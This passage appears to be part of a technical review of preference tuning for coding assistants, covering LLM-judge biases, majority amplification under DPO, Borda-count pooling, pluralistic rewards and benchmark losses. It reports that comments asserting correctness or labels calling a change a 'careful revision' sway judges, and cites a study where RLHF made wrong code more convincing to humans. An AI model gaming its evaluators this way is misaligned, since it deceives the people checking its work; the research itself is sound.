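The judges also differ from one another. In chat, Prometheus 2's weight on completeness and precision was 0.94 higher than the users', while Llama-3.1-70B's was 0.61 lower. The study lists 35 such gaps for individual judges, but it made about 390 comparisons at the usual 95% level, so around 20 would be expected by chance. The eight pooled differences are more trustworthy. However, every judge is compared with the same 500 or so human votes, so an error in the human weight would shift all the gaps in the same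 direction, and pooling the judges wouldn't remove it. The labels for which answer was clearer also came from a language model, GPT-5.1. Its labels were similar when it repeated the task (a correlation of 0.91), which shows that they are consistent but not that they match developers' judgments of clarity.

### Four kinds of verbosity

People often say that LLM judges give higher scores to long answers. A coding answer can be long because of the explanation around the code, the comments inside it, the code itself, or extra error-handling checks, and the evidence is different for each.

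The case is strongest for explanations in chat. GPT-5's weight for explaining the code was 0.36 higher than the users', so a better explanation raised an answer's odds of winning about 1.4 times as much with GPT-5 as with users. Three other judges had gaps of about 0.3. Mittal and colleagues summarize this by saying that judges prefer longer explanations and humans prefer shorter ones. By themselves, though, the gaps show only that judges give explanations more weight than users do. The criterion describes clear and detailed explanations, which aren't always long.

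For comments, the judges seem to err in the other direction. The editing version of explicitness and clarity includes "clear, detailed documentation", and judges undervalued it. In one published example, the developer picked the edit with more comments and less error handling, and the judge picked the other. Developers can want both fewer paragraphs in chat and more comments in the file, because they read a chat explanation before using the code, while a comment stays in the file for whoever changes the code later. The experts in the previous section also disagreed about commenting more than about anything else, so an average weight hides a lot of variation.

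Comments can also sway automated judges when they shouldn't. *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (2025) tested judges on code in five programming languages and found that comments claiming the code was correct made verdicts more favourable. In one case, a judge correctly rejected a program, then accepted the same program after such a change. Longer variable names and appeals to authority also made verdicts more favourable. Every judge tested was susceptible, and larger models weren't reliably more resistant.

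Written criteria, such as the readability rubric described in the first section, can add to this. In Weyssow and colleagues' grading template, three of the four readability questions are about comments or documentation.

There is little evidence that judges like longer code more than people do. All three settings had a criterion for conciseness, and no individual judge differed detectably from the users on any of them. In *Bias in the Loop*, Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026) found the opposite tendency in a small judge, Qwen3-4B. They left the answers unchanged and only told the judge that the first was extended and highly detailed and the second concise. When the first answer was the correct one, the judge's accuracy on code generation fell from 67.5% to 57.6%. This was an effect of the label, and the judge might react differently to code that really is long.

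The only evidence on error handling is the one edit and two criteria on which no judge differed detectably from the users. With about 500 pairs per setting, a moderate difference could have gone unnoticed. An average preference would also be least useful for error handling, because a check for a missing file is clutter in a script that runs once but necessary on a server.

A preference pair usually mixes several of these. An assistant trained on votes for the long reset function could learn to write more comments, write longer functions or use secure generators.

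### When the judge's preferences become the target

When an LLM judge labels the training data, the assistant learns to write code that the judge prefers, so training encourages whatever the judge overvalues.

The regression weights give a rough idea of how strong this effect could be, because they have the same unit as scores in the Bradley-Terry formula. Suppose users gave explanations no weight and GPT-5 gave them a weight of 0.355, the size of its gap. GPT-5 would then pick the better explained of two otherwise equal answers 59% of the time, and a reward model fitted to its verdicts would score that answer 0.355 points higher.

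Training can turn the judge's slight preference, 59%, into a nearly universal habit in the assistant. It pushes the assistant toward the answers with the highest reward, and only the penalty for drifting from the starting model limits that push. If β is the strength of the penalty, the ideal result of training multiplies the odds of one answer over another by exp(difference in reward/β). With β = 0.1, a common setting for DPO, a difference of 0.355 multiplies the odds by about 35. An assistant that at first gave the longer explanation half of the time would end up giving it 97% of the time, including to users who never asked for it. Real training stops short of this ideal, and other qualities compete with explanation for the reward.

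Human votes can also turn a slight majority preference among users into a uniform style, but the majority at least wanted that style. With an automated judge, the assistant may acquire a habit that most of its users would vote against.

### Are judges at least cheap and consistent?

People usually defend LLM judges on practical grounds. The judges cost little, don't get tired and can compare every possible pair of answers, which no group of developers would agree to do. Human judges have faults too, as the 86% of votes for the upper completion shows. A lab can deal with order effects by running the LLM judge twice on each pair, with the answers swapped the second time, and discarding the pairs where its preferred answer changes.

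Zhao and colleagues tested consistency on pairs in which one answer passes the tests and the other fails, so the choice isn't a matter of taste. On code generation, Qwen3-4B picked the correct program 67.5% of the time when it came first and 75.4% when it came second. Order made almost no difference on easy pairs (91.2% and 91.8%) but mattered more on hard ones (39.9% and 52.1%), where the judge was less able to tell the answers apart on their merits.

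That is a problem for questions of style, where both answers are often acceptable. Claude Sonnet 4 gave consistent verdicts on 82% of the completion pairs that Mittal and colleagues used. The newer Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so on only 35% of the pairs in the expert study from the previous section, which were meant to differ only in style. The two studies used different models and prompts, so the comparison is loose, but it fits the same pattern. If that pattern holds, discarding inconsistent verdicts would have the same drawback as filtering out ambiguous labels, because it would leave mostly pairs in which one answer is plainly better.

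Swapping the order of the answers also can't remove a bias caused by how an answer is described. When Zhao and colleagues described the first answer as a refined revision and the second as the original draft, Qwen3-4B's accuracy at judging generated code was 76.7% if the first was correct and 65.5% if the second was. An agent could therefore gain an advantage by describing its own change as a careful revision, whichever position it appears in. But telling the judge that 90% of developers preferred the style of the correct answer lowered its accuracy to 61.3%, so not every flattering label helps. The researchers tested mostly small models, but a GPT model was affected too. Its accuracy at recognizing a correct unit test fell from 77.5% to 62.5% when a note described the correct one as including "rich formatting and engaging trivia".

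A consistent judge can still be a poor one. Mittal and colleagues tested two reward models that score each answer on its own, so the order of the answers can't affect the scores. The models matched 46% and 47% of the votes on edits and 52% and 53% in chat, which is about chance.

Consistency can make a judge's bias more harmful. If a developer picks the upper completion out of habit, the error averages out over enough votes when the order is random. But a judge that overvalues explanations makes the same error in every batch of labels, so collecting more labels only trains the assistant to repeat it more reliably. A lab that uses a judge for most of its labels therefore still needs votes from developers in the setting where they will use the assistant, to measure and correct the judge's bias. A few hundred pairs may not be enough, given how uncertain the weights in this study still are.

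## Training on one reward for all developers

A lab that collects its labels from working developers avoids the biases of automated judges. But if it pools those labels into one reward, every user still gets an assistant trained on the same scores. When developers disagree, training on those scores amplifies a modest majority preference, just as it amplifies a judge's slight bias. The highest-scoring style may also not be the one most developers prefer.

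### How 60% becomes 98%

Suppose 60% of developers prefer few comments, 40% prefer many, and two answers differ only in how many comments they have. A reward model that fits this split with the Bradley-Terry formula scores the answer with fewer comments higher by ln(0.6/0.4) = ln 1.5, or about 0.41 points.

Reinforcement learning then looks for the mix of answers that best balances reward against drift from the starting model. Write π(y) for the probability that the assistant gives answer y, and π₀(y) for the probability it started with. Training maximizes the average, over the assistant's own answers, of

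r(y) − β · ln(π(y)/π₀(y))

where β is the strength of the penalty for drifting. At the best mix, moving a little probability from one answer to another can't raise the total. That is only true if the expression above has the same value for every answer, and solving for π(y) gives

π(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. DPO aims for the same mix without computing r separately.

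With two styles, training multiplies the odds of few comments by exp(ln 1.5/β), or 1.5^(1/β). For β = 0.1 that is 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. An assistant that used both styles equally often before training would write few comments 98% of the time afterward. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) derives the same result and puts typical values of β between 0.01 and 0.1. The table shows the share of answers with few comments after training from an even start.

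| Developers who prefer few comments | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 55% | 55% | 88% | over 99.99% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | over 99.99% |
| 80% | 80% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |

These figures assume that the reward model has learned the split exactly, that the answers differ only in commenting, that training reaches its optimum, and that the assistant starts out using both styles equally often. None of these will hold exactly in real training. The result depends heavily on the starting rate. If the assistant initially writes few comments 10% of the time, the same training raises that to 87%, but from 1% it reaches only 37%. A style that most developers prefer can therefore remain in the minority because the original model rarely used it.

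In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) found that two small models usually started out giving one of two answers drawn for the same request far more probability than the other. They suspect that length is part of the reason, since every additional word lowers a text's probability. But they compared individual answers. When comparing styles, the relevant quantity is the total probability of all the answers written in each style, and these totals may be much more even.

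Slocum and colleagues regard amplification as a fault. For example, an assistant misrepresents what people think if it gives the majority's answer 99% of the time when asked about the best way to reduce income inequality. The objection is weaker for code. If 60% of developers prefer few comments, an assistant that wrote few comments 60% of the time at random would give developers the style they prefer in 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of cases, compared with 60% for one that always wrote few comments. The random assistant would also change style between functions in the same file, which hardly anyone wants. But it would be fairer to the minority, who would get their style 40% of the time instead of almost never.

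Amplifying the majority's preference helps if the 40% are mistakes, because it then works like a vote that cancels out random errors, as Slocum and colleagues acknowledge. So whether it does harm on questions of style depends on how much of the disagreement is stable, which nobody seems to have measured properly for code.

Both teams also propose changes to the penalty. Slocum and colleagues divide it into one term that keeps the assistant close to the starting model and another that rewards variety, so that a lab can adjust each separately. In theory, one setting reproduces the population's split exactly, but in practice quality fell before they reached it, and an intermediate setting worked best. Xiao and colleagues' first version had a similar guarantee, but it made one small model produce largely meaningless text. Their second version, which applies the correction only to plausible text,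 reduced the mismatch with the reward model's preferences by 29% in one model and 41% in the other. Both teams trained on a public collection of chat preferences, and neither measured coding style.

### A winner that loses the vote

With more than two styles, pooling can also change which style wins. For example, developers might rank three versions of a function: a terse one, a medium one with a few comments, and a documented one with a comment on nearly every step. In this example, 55% of the developers prefer terse, then medium, then documented, and the other 45% prefer medium, then documented, then terse.

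| Style | Against terse | Against medium | Against documented | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terse | – | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| Medium | 45% | – | 100% | 72.5% |
| Documented | 45% | 0% | – | 22.5% |

Terse wins both of its head-to-head votes. But a Bradley-Terry model fitted to equal numbers of all three comparisons puts medium 0.53 points above terse, and terse 0.99 points above documented. It predicts that 63% of developers prefer medium to terse, when 55% prefer terse. With β = 0.1 and a starting model that writes all three styles equally often, the trained assistant would write medium answers more than 99% of the time. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) has an example with the same structure, in which five people rank three colours and the pooled reward is highest for red, although three of the five prefer blue.

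This happens because each style has only one score. All developers prefer medium to documented, so medium must score far above documented. But 45% of developers prefer documented to terse, so documented can't score too far below terse. Fitting both preferences reasonably well requires scoring medium above terse.

If the lab leaves the documented version out of its comparisons, terse leads medium by 0.20 points and the trained assistant writes terse answers 88% of the time, even though no developer's preferences have changed. If the lab draws both answers in each pair at random from the same pool, medium leads once documented answers make up more than 10% of that pool. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) finds the same weakness in DPO, where the best solution depends on how the lab samples the alternatives, even with unlimited data.

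The pool usually comes from a language model, which may write one answer in many slightly different forms. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), a survey of voting theory applied to AI training, points out that such near-duplicates can shift the learned scores. A model that produced the documented function in ten wordings would help medium win. One remedy the survey describes is to give less weight to answers that have many close neighbours. For code, though, someone has to define "close", because two functions that differ only in their variable names get the same test results, but a developer who cares about names would not consider them duplicates.

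### Hidden context and the Borda count

The example is a case of a general result from *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023). The paper uses the term hidden context for anything that affects a label but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the rater's identity, the project they had in mind, the quality they were judging or a momentary lapse of attention. It proves that when context is hidden, Bradley-Terry learning ranks answers by their Borda count, which is an answer's average win rate against the alternatives.

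Fitting the model adjusts each answer's score until its average predicted win rate equals its average observed win rate. For medium, the predictions are 63% against terse and 82% against documented, which average 72.5%, as in the table. A higher score means a higher predicted win rate against every opponent, so the scores must rank the answers in the same order as their average win rates.

This assumes unlimited data and a separate, freely adjustable score for each answer. Real reward models compute all scores with the same parameters, which can cause a worse failure. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a simple reward model of this kind can score one answer below another even though every rater prefers the first, which the plain Borda count never does. The model misorders the unanimous pair because doing so lets it fit the many other comparisons that depend on the same parameters.

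Borda count also doesn't reflect how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that pooling still ranks answers by their average benefit if hidden context makes people's valuations vary in the same way for every answer, so it copes well with ordinary inconsistency. It can fail when the context matters much more for some answers than for others. For example, extra comments might make 60% of developers scroll for an extra minute but save five minutes each for the other 40%, who have inherited unfamiliar code. The comments would save 1.4 minutes per developer on average but lose the vote 60 to 40. Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that no method can reliably recover the average benefit from such labels alone, however many there are.

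They also point out that raters can gain by misreporting their preferences. If the developers who like terse code claimed to prefer documented code to medium code, medium's average would fall to 45% and terse would win. Paid raters have little reason to do this, but developers have more if they know that their clicks train the tool they use every day.

### Would another voting rule be better?

Many labs collect several judgements on each pair and keep only the majority's choice. According to Halpern and colleagues, this replaces Borda with the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by the number of head-to-head votes they win. Terse would then come first if each majority reflected the whole population. With three raters per pair, terse would win the label against medium 57% of the time, and medium would still get the highest score. Changing the winner would take about 20 raters per pair. Majority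 labels also discard the size of each majority. With enough raters per pair, a 55% preference produces nearly the same labels as a unanimous one, which makes amplification worse.

Another option is a maximal lottery, a mix of answers that no other mix beats on average in head-to-head majority votes. If one answer wins every such vote, as the terse answer does here, the lottery always picks it, whether or not the documented answer is included. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, the lottery gives each of the three some probability. Nash learning from human feedback aims to train the assistant toward such a mix by comparing its answers directly with those of a competing version of the assistant, without a reward score.

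*Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) compares training methods by how many times greater the average benefit could be with the best possible assistant than with the trained one, in the worst case consistent with the labels. Nash learning achieves the best guarantee that any method can offer. Standard preference tuning has a weaker guarantee, and it has none if the lab doesn't draw the comparison pairs independently.

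A worst-case guarantee doesn't settle what a coding assistant should do in an ordinary case. In the example, Nash learning gives 45% of developers their last choice, while Borda gives everyone their first or second. Halpern and colleagues say Borda tends to favour answers that many people find acceptable over answers that some love and others reject. Critics complain that the results are bland. For comments in a stranger's code, blandness seems a reasonable aim, because few developers would be put off by a medium amount of commenting.

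 Its real weakness is that the outcome depends on which alternatives the lab happened to sample.

### The case for one shared reward

The simplest argument for a single reward is that other people also read the code a developer asks for. Reviewers read it before it goes live and maintainers read it years later, so an assistant that follows one developer's taste imposes it on them too. But those readers work on a particular project, while the pooled reward reflects the average preference of all raters. Of the developers who told Mokhova and colleagues that project requirements shape their choices, 88% worked on company projects. This suggests that the team's preferences are often the ones that matter, which supports putting them ahead of the individual's but doesn't support putting the worldwide average first.

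A second argument is that conventions are useful even when they are arbitrary. Go comes with a formatter that leaves programmers almost no choice about layout, so a newcomer finds the same layout in any Go project. A shared reward might do the same for comments and function length. Amplification is an advantage here, because a convention that people follow 98% of the time is more useful than one they follow 60% of the time. However, conventions work because people know them and can look them up. The style a reward model rewards isn't written down anywhere, and retraining on a different pool of answers can change it without anyone deciding to. A project with its own convention also becomes less consistent when the assistant introduces another.

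The 1,642 users in Copilot Arena cast about seven votes each in three months, far too few to train a separate reward model for every user. But a model of one person's preferences can build on data from other people. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) describes low-rank reward modeling, which learns a handful of basic reward functions from everyone's data and represents each person by a set of weights on them. Very few comparisons are enough to estimate one person's weights. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) studies a model that infers a new person's reward from a few examples in its input. Seven votes can be useful even with simple methods. If developers fall into two camps and each vote points to the right camp 75% of the time, the majority of seven votes identifies the camp 93% of the time, though distinguishing twenty kinds of taste would take many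 more votes.

The last argument is that an assistant needs a default anyway. A new user with an empty project has no history to learn from, and the assistant still has to decide how much to comment. This justifies having a starting style, but not keeping it once the user has asked for something else or opened a project with two hundred uncommented files. When the request includes that information, it is no longer hidden context, and a single reward model can in principle learn to score the same function differently for different projects, provided the raters saw the projects too.

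Together, these arguments support pooling developers' preferences to set a default style and letting the project override it, rather than applying one style to everyone. The Borda count's tendency to favor compromises is useful for choosing that default.

### Rewards that show disagreement

Several designs keep more information than a single score without training a separate model for each developer. One is distributional preference learning, from Siththaranjan and colleagues, which gives each answer a range of possible scores. In one version, the reward model outputs a mean and a variance for each answer, and the probability that answer A beats answer B depends on the difference between their means relative to their combined spread. An answer that some raters love and others hate should get a wider distribution than one that everyone finds acceptable.

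The researchers tested this on chat data in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, without telling the model which was which. They measured how much of the variation in scores the answers themselves explained. The result was 0.89 for the helpfulness labels and 0.77 for the harmlessness labels, but only 0.53 for the two combined, which showed that the model's input was missing information. The researchers then tried prompts meant to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined labels scored the harmful answer higher 25% of the time. A distributional model that used a score near the bottom of each answer's range did so 13% of the time, though its accuracy on helpfulness was two points lower than the ordinary model's.

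A coding assistant could treat a wide distribution as a sign that it should check the project's conventions or ask the user. Scoring by the bottom of the range would help less with style, because it would steer everyone towards whatever nobody dislikes. The width also doesn't show which raters prefer what, or whether they hold firm opinions or just answer inconsistently.

### Rewards for a named quality

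*Themis* (Paul, Gurevych and Glavaš, 2026) tested another design directly on code. Its reward model reads the request, the code and an instruction that names the quality to judge: correctness, speed, memory use, readability and maintainability, or security. The model was trained on more than 350,000 preference pairs. Many came from changes programmers had made to public projects, with the later version treated as the preferred one. The table shows how often several versions of the 8-billion-parameter model scored the preferred code higher.

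| Version | All pairs | Readability and maintainability | Security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with named qualities, asked about one | 89.8% | 86.1% | 93.3% |
| Same model, asked about all five at once | 88.2% | 82.5% | 91.4% |
| Trained without named qualities | 87.9% | 82.1% | 91.9% |
| Five single-quality models merged into one | 77.1% | 62.4% | 78.4% |

Naming the quality improved the overall score by only two points, but readability by four. The gain is probably larger for readability because a change that makes code more readable may also make it longer or slower, and the model can't infer which of these matters unless someone specifies it.

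The poor result for merging is only limited evidence against separate rewards, because Paul and colleagues combined the parameters of five models rather than running all five and adding up their scores. They suspect that the models used very different scales, since Bradley-Terry training doesn't fix a common one. A stronger objection to separate rewards is that each model did worse even on the quality it was trained to judge. The one trained only on readability pairs reached 71.1% on readability, 15 points less than the model trained on all five qualities together. The qualities evidently have a lot in common, and a model trained on only one can't learn from the data for the others.

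Separate scores let a developer or team decide how much each should count. *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment* (2023) extends DPO to several weighted objectives, as an alternative to following the majority of raters. A team could then give brevity more weight than explanation without collecting new labels.

None of this resolves disagreement about a single quality. Each pair in the Themis data has one label. Some labels come from changes that one project accepted as improvements but another might have rejected. A model trained on such pairs can separate readability from speed, but it still pools different developers' ideas of what is readable.

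### Rewards for groups of raters

Mixture models handle disagreement between groups of like-minded raters by learning a reward for each group. *MiCRo* (2025) assumes a fixed number of groups and lets the weight of each depend on the request. For a coding assistant, it could give more weight to the group that likes extensive comments when the request concerns a public library. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) argue in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* that averaging over differences between raters gives inaccurate rewards and serves subgroups poorly.

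To find the groups, a lab needs to know which comparisons came from the same person. With one comparison per rater, a population split evenly between two firm opinions produces the same data as one in which nobody has a preference. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per rater can be enough to tell these populations apart under fairly mild conditions. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, also find ordinary two-way comparisons inadequate and argue for asking raters to compare three answers. Keeping an anonymous rater identifier with each comparison takes almost no effort, and a lab that discards it can't recover the groups later.

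Even with a reward for each group, a lab needs a rule for users whose group it doesn't know. *Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (2024) looks for assistants that can't be made better for one group without becoming worse for another. In the example with three styles, this rules out the documented style, because everyone prefers the medium style to it, but leaves both medium and terse as options.

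MaxMin-RLHF, which *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lists as an alternative to pooling, goes further and maximizes the reward of the worst-served group. Suppose both groups value their first choice at 1, their second at 0.6 and their last at 0. The terse style gives one group 0, while the medium style gives both at least 0.6. A random mix of 29% terse and 71% medium does better by this standard, giving each group 0.71, but would make the assistant's style unpredictable. The rule also requires the groups' scores to be comparable. It ignores the groups' sizes, so a few developers who placed zero value on code without a comment on every line could determine the style for everyone else.

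The language-model experiments on distributional rewards and the two corrected penalties used chat data, so Themis remains the clearest evidence on code, but it has no labels from raters who disagree. The ratings that Mokhova and colleagues collected could help, because each expert judged enough pairs for researchers to fit one, two or five rewards to part of the ratings and see which number best predicts the rest.

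## Whether preference tuning lowers scores on coding tests

Training on any reward changes parameters that also store the model's knowledge of programming, so an assistant could learn to comment code the way developers like but get worse at writing code that works. Researchers call such a loss an alignment tax. Most studies that have looked for one in code used direct preference optimization (DPO).

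### How DPO can make good answers less likely

Write y⁺ for the preferred program in a pair and y⁻ for the rejected one. As before, π and π₀ are an answer's probabilities under the trained model and the reference copy, and β is the strength of the penalty for drifting. For each pair, DPO computes

loss = −ln σ(β · [ln(π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)) − ln(π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻))])

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)), and it adjusts the model to make the average loss as small as possible.

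The loss depends only on the gap between two changes. Training can widen that gap by making y⁺ more likely or y⁻ less likely. It can also make both less likely, as long as y⁻ falls by a larger factor. Suppose the reference model gives y⁺ a probability of 30%, y⁻ 20% and all other programs together 50%. The loss starts at ln 2, or 0.69. If training changes these probabilities to 20%, 0.2% and 79.8%, the loss with β = 0.1 drops to 0.51, although the preferred program has become less likely. Whether the model has improved depends on whether the other programs are better than y⁺ or broken, which doesn't affect the loss because they aren't in the pair.

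Yin, Ni and Yang (2026), in *Aligning with Human Coding Preferences for Improving Code Generation*, use a similar example and show that real models behave this way. They trained three small models on 2,500 pairs and checked the probabilities of the programs in 500 of those pairs after every 100 updates. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains only on the preferred programs, made those programs more likely. DPO lowered the probability of every program they tracked, including the preferred ones, though the probabilities of the rejected ones fell fastest. This also happened when DPO followed supervised fine-tuning. The lost probability went to whatever answer was already most likely. Earlier researchers had named this the squeezing effect.

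Pairs of programs often share most of their text, which probably makes this worse. For example, giving the short password-reset function a secure reset token changes only one line. A language model predicts each piece of text from what comes before it, so if training makes the last line less likely in the rejected program, it will tend to do the same in the preferred program, where the preceding text is almost identical. *Beyond Passing Tests* describes a related problem in security training. The few tokens that make a program secure have little influence on a loss computed over the whole program, so several methods apply the loss only to the parts that differ.

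Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, reached a similar conclusion from theory. They proved that any model that proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, can produce also minimizes the DPO loss, but that DPO can produce models PPO would not. With PPO, the model generates new answers during training, and the penalty for drifting from the original model applies to them, while DPO uses only the answers in its data. In a toy problem with eight possible answers to each prompt, DPO raised the probability of one answer outside its data from 0.11 to 0.23.

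In that study, DPO scored 0% on competition programming problems, while a PPO model with 34 billion parameters solved 22.4% when it could submit ten programs chosen from a thousand attempts. None of the more recent DPO runs described below left a competent model unable to solve any problems, so the 0% is a severe failure of a particular setup rather than a typical DPO result.

### Forgetting and labels that ignore correctness

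Correctness can also drop because of catastrophic forgetting, in which further training on a narrow set of examples overwrites skills the model had before. This is not specific to DPO. Supervised fine-tuning can cause it too, so researchers who want to attribute a drop to the preference pairs have to compare the tuned model with one that received only the supervised step.

The labels may also favor code that doesn't work. GPT-3.5 labelled the pairs in CodeUltraFeedback, the dataset from Weyssow and colleagues described in the first section. When the researchers asked GPT-3.5 to rate solutions to test problems for correctness and usefulness, it gave similar ratings to programs that passed and failed. GPT-4 rated the passing ones clearly higher. GPT-3.5 could therefore easily rate a well-commented program with a bug above a plain one that works, and training on such labels would make a model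 more likely to write programs like the first.

In 2024, Wen and colleagues reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that training on human feedback made a model no better at solving programming problems but made its wrong answers more convincing. When people had a few minutes to check each program, the rate at which they accepted wrong ones rose by 18.3%. Test scores alone wouldn't show this harm, because the number of correct programs barely changed.

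### Tuning on passing and failing programs

Sivapiran and Uddin (2026), in *Reward-Free Code Alignment from Pretrained or Fine-Tuned LLM*, ran the broadest experiment on small models. They tuned the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of five models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters: two sizes of DeepSeek-Coder (1.3B and 7B), CodeLlama 7B, Qwen2.5-Coder 7B and Llama 3 8B. Each model wrote several answers to each of its own practice tasks. The researchers ran the answers and paired a random passing answer with a random failing one, which gave about 33,000 to 70,000 pairs per model.

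They first trained each model only on the passing answers. Then they applied either DPO or BoNBoN, which trains a model to imitate the best of several sampled answers and also contrasts the best with the worst. The table shows their HumanEval scores for the instruction-tuned models as the number of problems solved out of 164.

| Instruction-tuned model | Before tuning | After supervised step | After DPO | After BoNBoN |
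|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 140 | 141 | 140 | 140 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 7B | 118 | 121 | 120 | 114 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B | 109 | 102 | 109 | 105 |
| Llama 3 8B | 100 | 95 | 92 | 89 |
| CodeLlama 7B | 64 | 67 | 61 | 59 |

Most of these changes are small enough to be chance. If two versions of a model get different results on 25 of the 164 problems, chance alone will typically produce a net difference of about five. So the five problems that Llama lost in the supervised step could be chance if taken alone. Llama's overall decline is unlikely to be luck, because after DPO it scored lower on 11 of the paper's 12 measures and tied on the other, although these measures overlap, since some use the same problems with more tests.

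Sivapiran and Uddin summarize these results in three ways that are hard to reconcile. They first write that when they tuned instruction-tuned models for correctness, 47.4% of cases got worse, 36.8% stayed flat and 15.8% improved. Elsewhere, including in the conclusion, they write that 51% improved, by an average of 4.9%. A third passage gives a success rate of 20% for functional tasks across both starting points. The first three percentages match 9, 7 and 3 cases out of 19, and the 51% figure, which is 51.4% before rounding, would fit 36 out of 70. The paper doesn't list the cases behind either count.

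The published scores support neither summary. Of 120 comparisons between models tuned with DPO or BoNBoN and their instruction-tuned starting models, 37 show an improvement, 16 a tie and 67 a decline. Llama accounts for 22 of the declines. For the other four models, 36 scores rose and 45 fell, which looks more like noise around a slight loss than a general failure. Five of Llama's 24 scores also look doubtful because the paper prints identical post-BoNBoN results for Llama's pretrained and instruction-tuned versions in five of seven problem categories, which may be a copying mistake.

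Percentages can also make a trivial change look dramatic. The pretrained CodeLlama's HumanEval score fell from 0.030 to 0.018, or from five solved problems to three, which the researchers describe as a 40% drop and a catastrophic failure. On MBPP, another set of short problems, the same training raised its score from 210 to 230 out of 378. Since the model solves more than half of MBPP and almost none of HumanEval, it probably has trouble with HumanEval's format rather than with programming.

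Pretrained models gained more than instruction-tuned ones, but from a lower starting point. After DPO, the pretrained Llama solved 87 HumanEval problems, up from 61, but the instruction-tuned version solved 100 without further training. Someone choosing a model to deploy would be better off using the instruction-tuned one as it is.

Developers' conflicting tastes can't explain any of these losses, because only test results determined the labels. The preferred program in each pair passed its tests and the rejected one failed. If tuning on such clear-cut labels can still make a model worse at programming, a drop in test scores after training on style preferences doesn't show that style and correctness conflict.

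The study also tuned models for style, but it gives no separate coding-test scores for those versions. It measured style with CODAL, a test of 500 requests from the CodeUltraFeedback project in which an LLM judge scores answers out of ten. The instruction-tuned Llama rose from 5.42 to 6.53 after DPO, two of the others moved by 0.01 and one by 0.03, and CodeLlama fell from 0.60 to 0.44. The CodeLlama result is hard to believe. Weyssow and colleagues gave the same model about 6 on the same test, also with GPT-3.5 as judge, so one of the two setups probably failed to get proper answers out of it. (Sivapiran and Uddin describe the lowest possible rating as 1, which makes an average of 0.60 odd in any case.)

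### Tuning for style and readability

Weyssow and colleagues trained the instruction-tuned CodeLlama 7B for style and ran coding tests on the result. They used about 100,000 requests with answers by GPT-4 for the supervised step, and 9,500 pairs of the highest- and lowest-rated answers in CodeUltraFeedback for DPO. In the table, HumanEval scores are the percentage of problems solved, and style scores are averages out of ten on CODAL.

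| Version | HumanEval, first attempt | HumanEval, ten attempts | Style, judged by GPT-3.5 | Style, judged by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 37.9 | 60.4 | 6.00 | 4.72 |
| Supervised step only | 51.2 | 82.9 | 6.51 | 5.84 |
| DPO only | 42.3 | 80.5 | 7.15 | 5.08 |
| Supervised step, then DPO | 43.1 | 75.6 | 7.36 | 5.85 |

DPO took away about 60% of the gain in coding scores that the supervised step had produced. The final model solves about 13 fewer of the 164 problems at the first attempt than the supervised model does. It also solves fewer in ten attempts, so it hasn't merely become less reliable on problems it can still solve. The researchers conclude that preference tuning doesn't hinder the model's ability to write correct code because the final model solves more problems than the original, but that comparison includes the gain from the supervised step.

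The model solved those 13 fewer problems, but its style score rose by 0.85 points when judged by GPT-3.5, whose labels it had trained on, and by 0.01 when judged by GPT-4. GPT-4's scores may have been biased toward the supervised version, which had been trained on GPT-4's answers. Still, a lab that looked only at GPT-3.5's scores would have seen a large improvement that GPT-4's scores didn't confirm. Without the supervised step, DPO improved both test scores and both style scores, so its effect depends a good deal on the model's earlier training.

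Lower scores after DPO don't show that readable code is more often wrong. The preference labels didn't reflect whether a program ran, so some of the preferred answers were probably broken. The answers also came from a pool of 14 models, and for 73% of requests the best-rated one came from a model other than GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. DPO may have pulled the model away from the GPT-4 solutions it had just been trained on and toward the output of weaker models.

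Yin and colleagues avoided the problem of broken answers by checking programs before pairing them. They used 4,500 competition-style problems to build separate sets of pairs for six qualities: correctness, security, efficiency, low complexity, brevity and the absence of "code smells" (patterns that a static checker flags as signs of poor design). For efficiency, complexity, brevity and code smells, both programs in every pair passed all the tests. They measured complexity by counting the independent paths through a program, so a function with many branches scores badly.

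The table shows how many of 500 new problems each of six models solved in five attempts with a program less complex than the reference solution. The last two columns give the share of each model's passing programs that were less complex than the reference.

| Model | Solved simply, supervised only | Solved simply, with DPO added | Share simple, supervised only | Share simple, with DPO added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
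| Llama 3.2 1B | 26 | 21 | 100% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B | 47 | 40 | 96.3% | 97.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B | 58 | 62 | 98.9% | 98.3% |
| Magicoder 6.7B | 109 | 99 | 96.9% | 97.5% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 100 | 99 | 98.7% | 98.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 114 | 102 | 96.2% | 97.6% |

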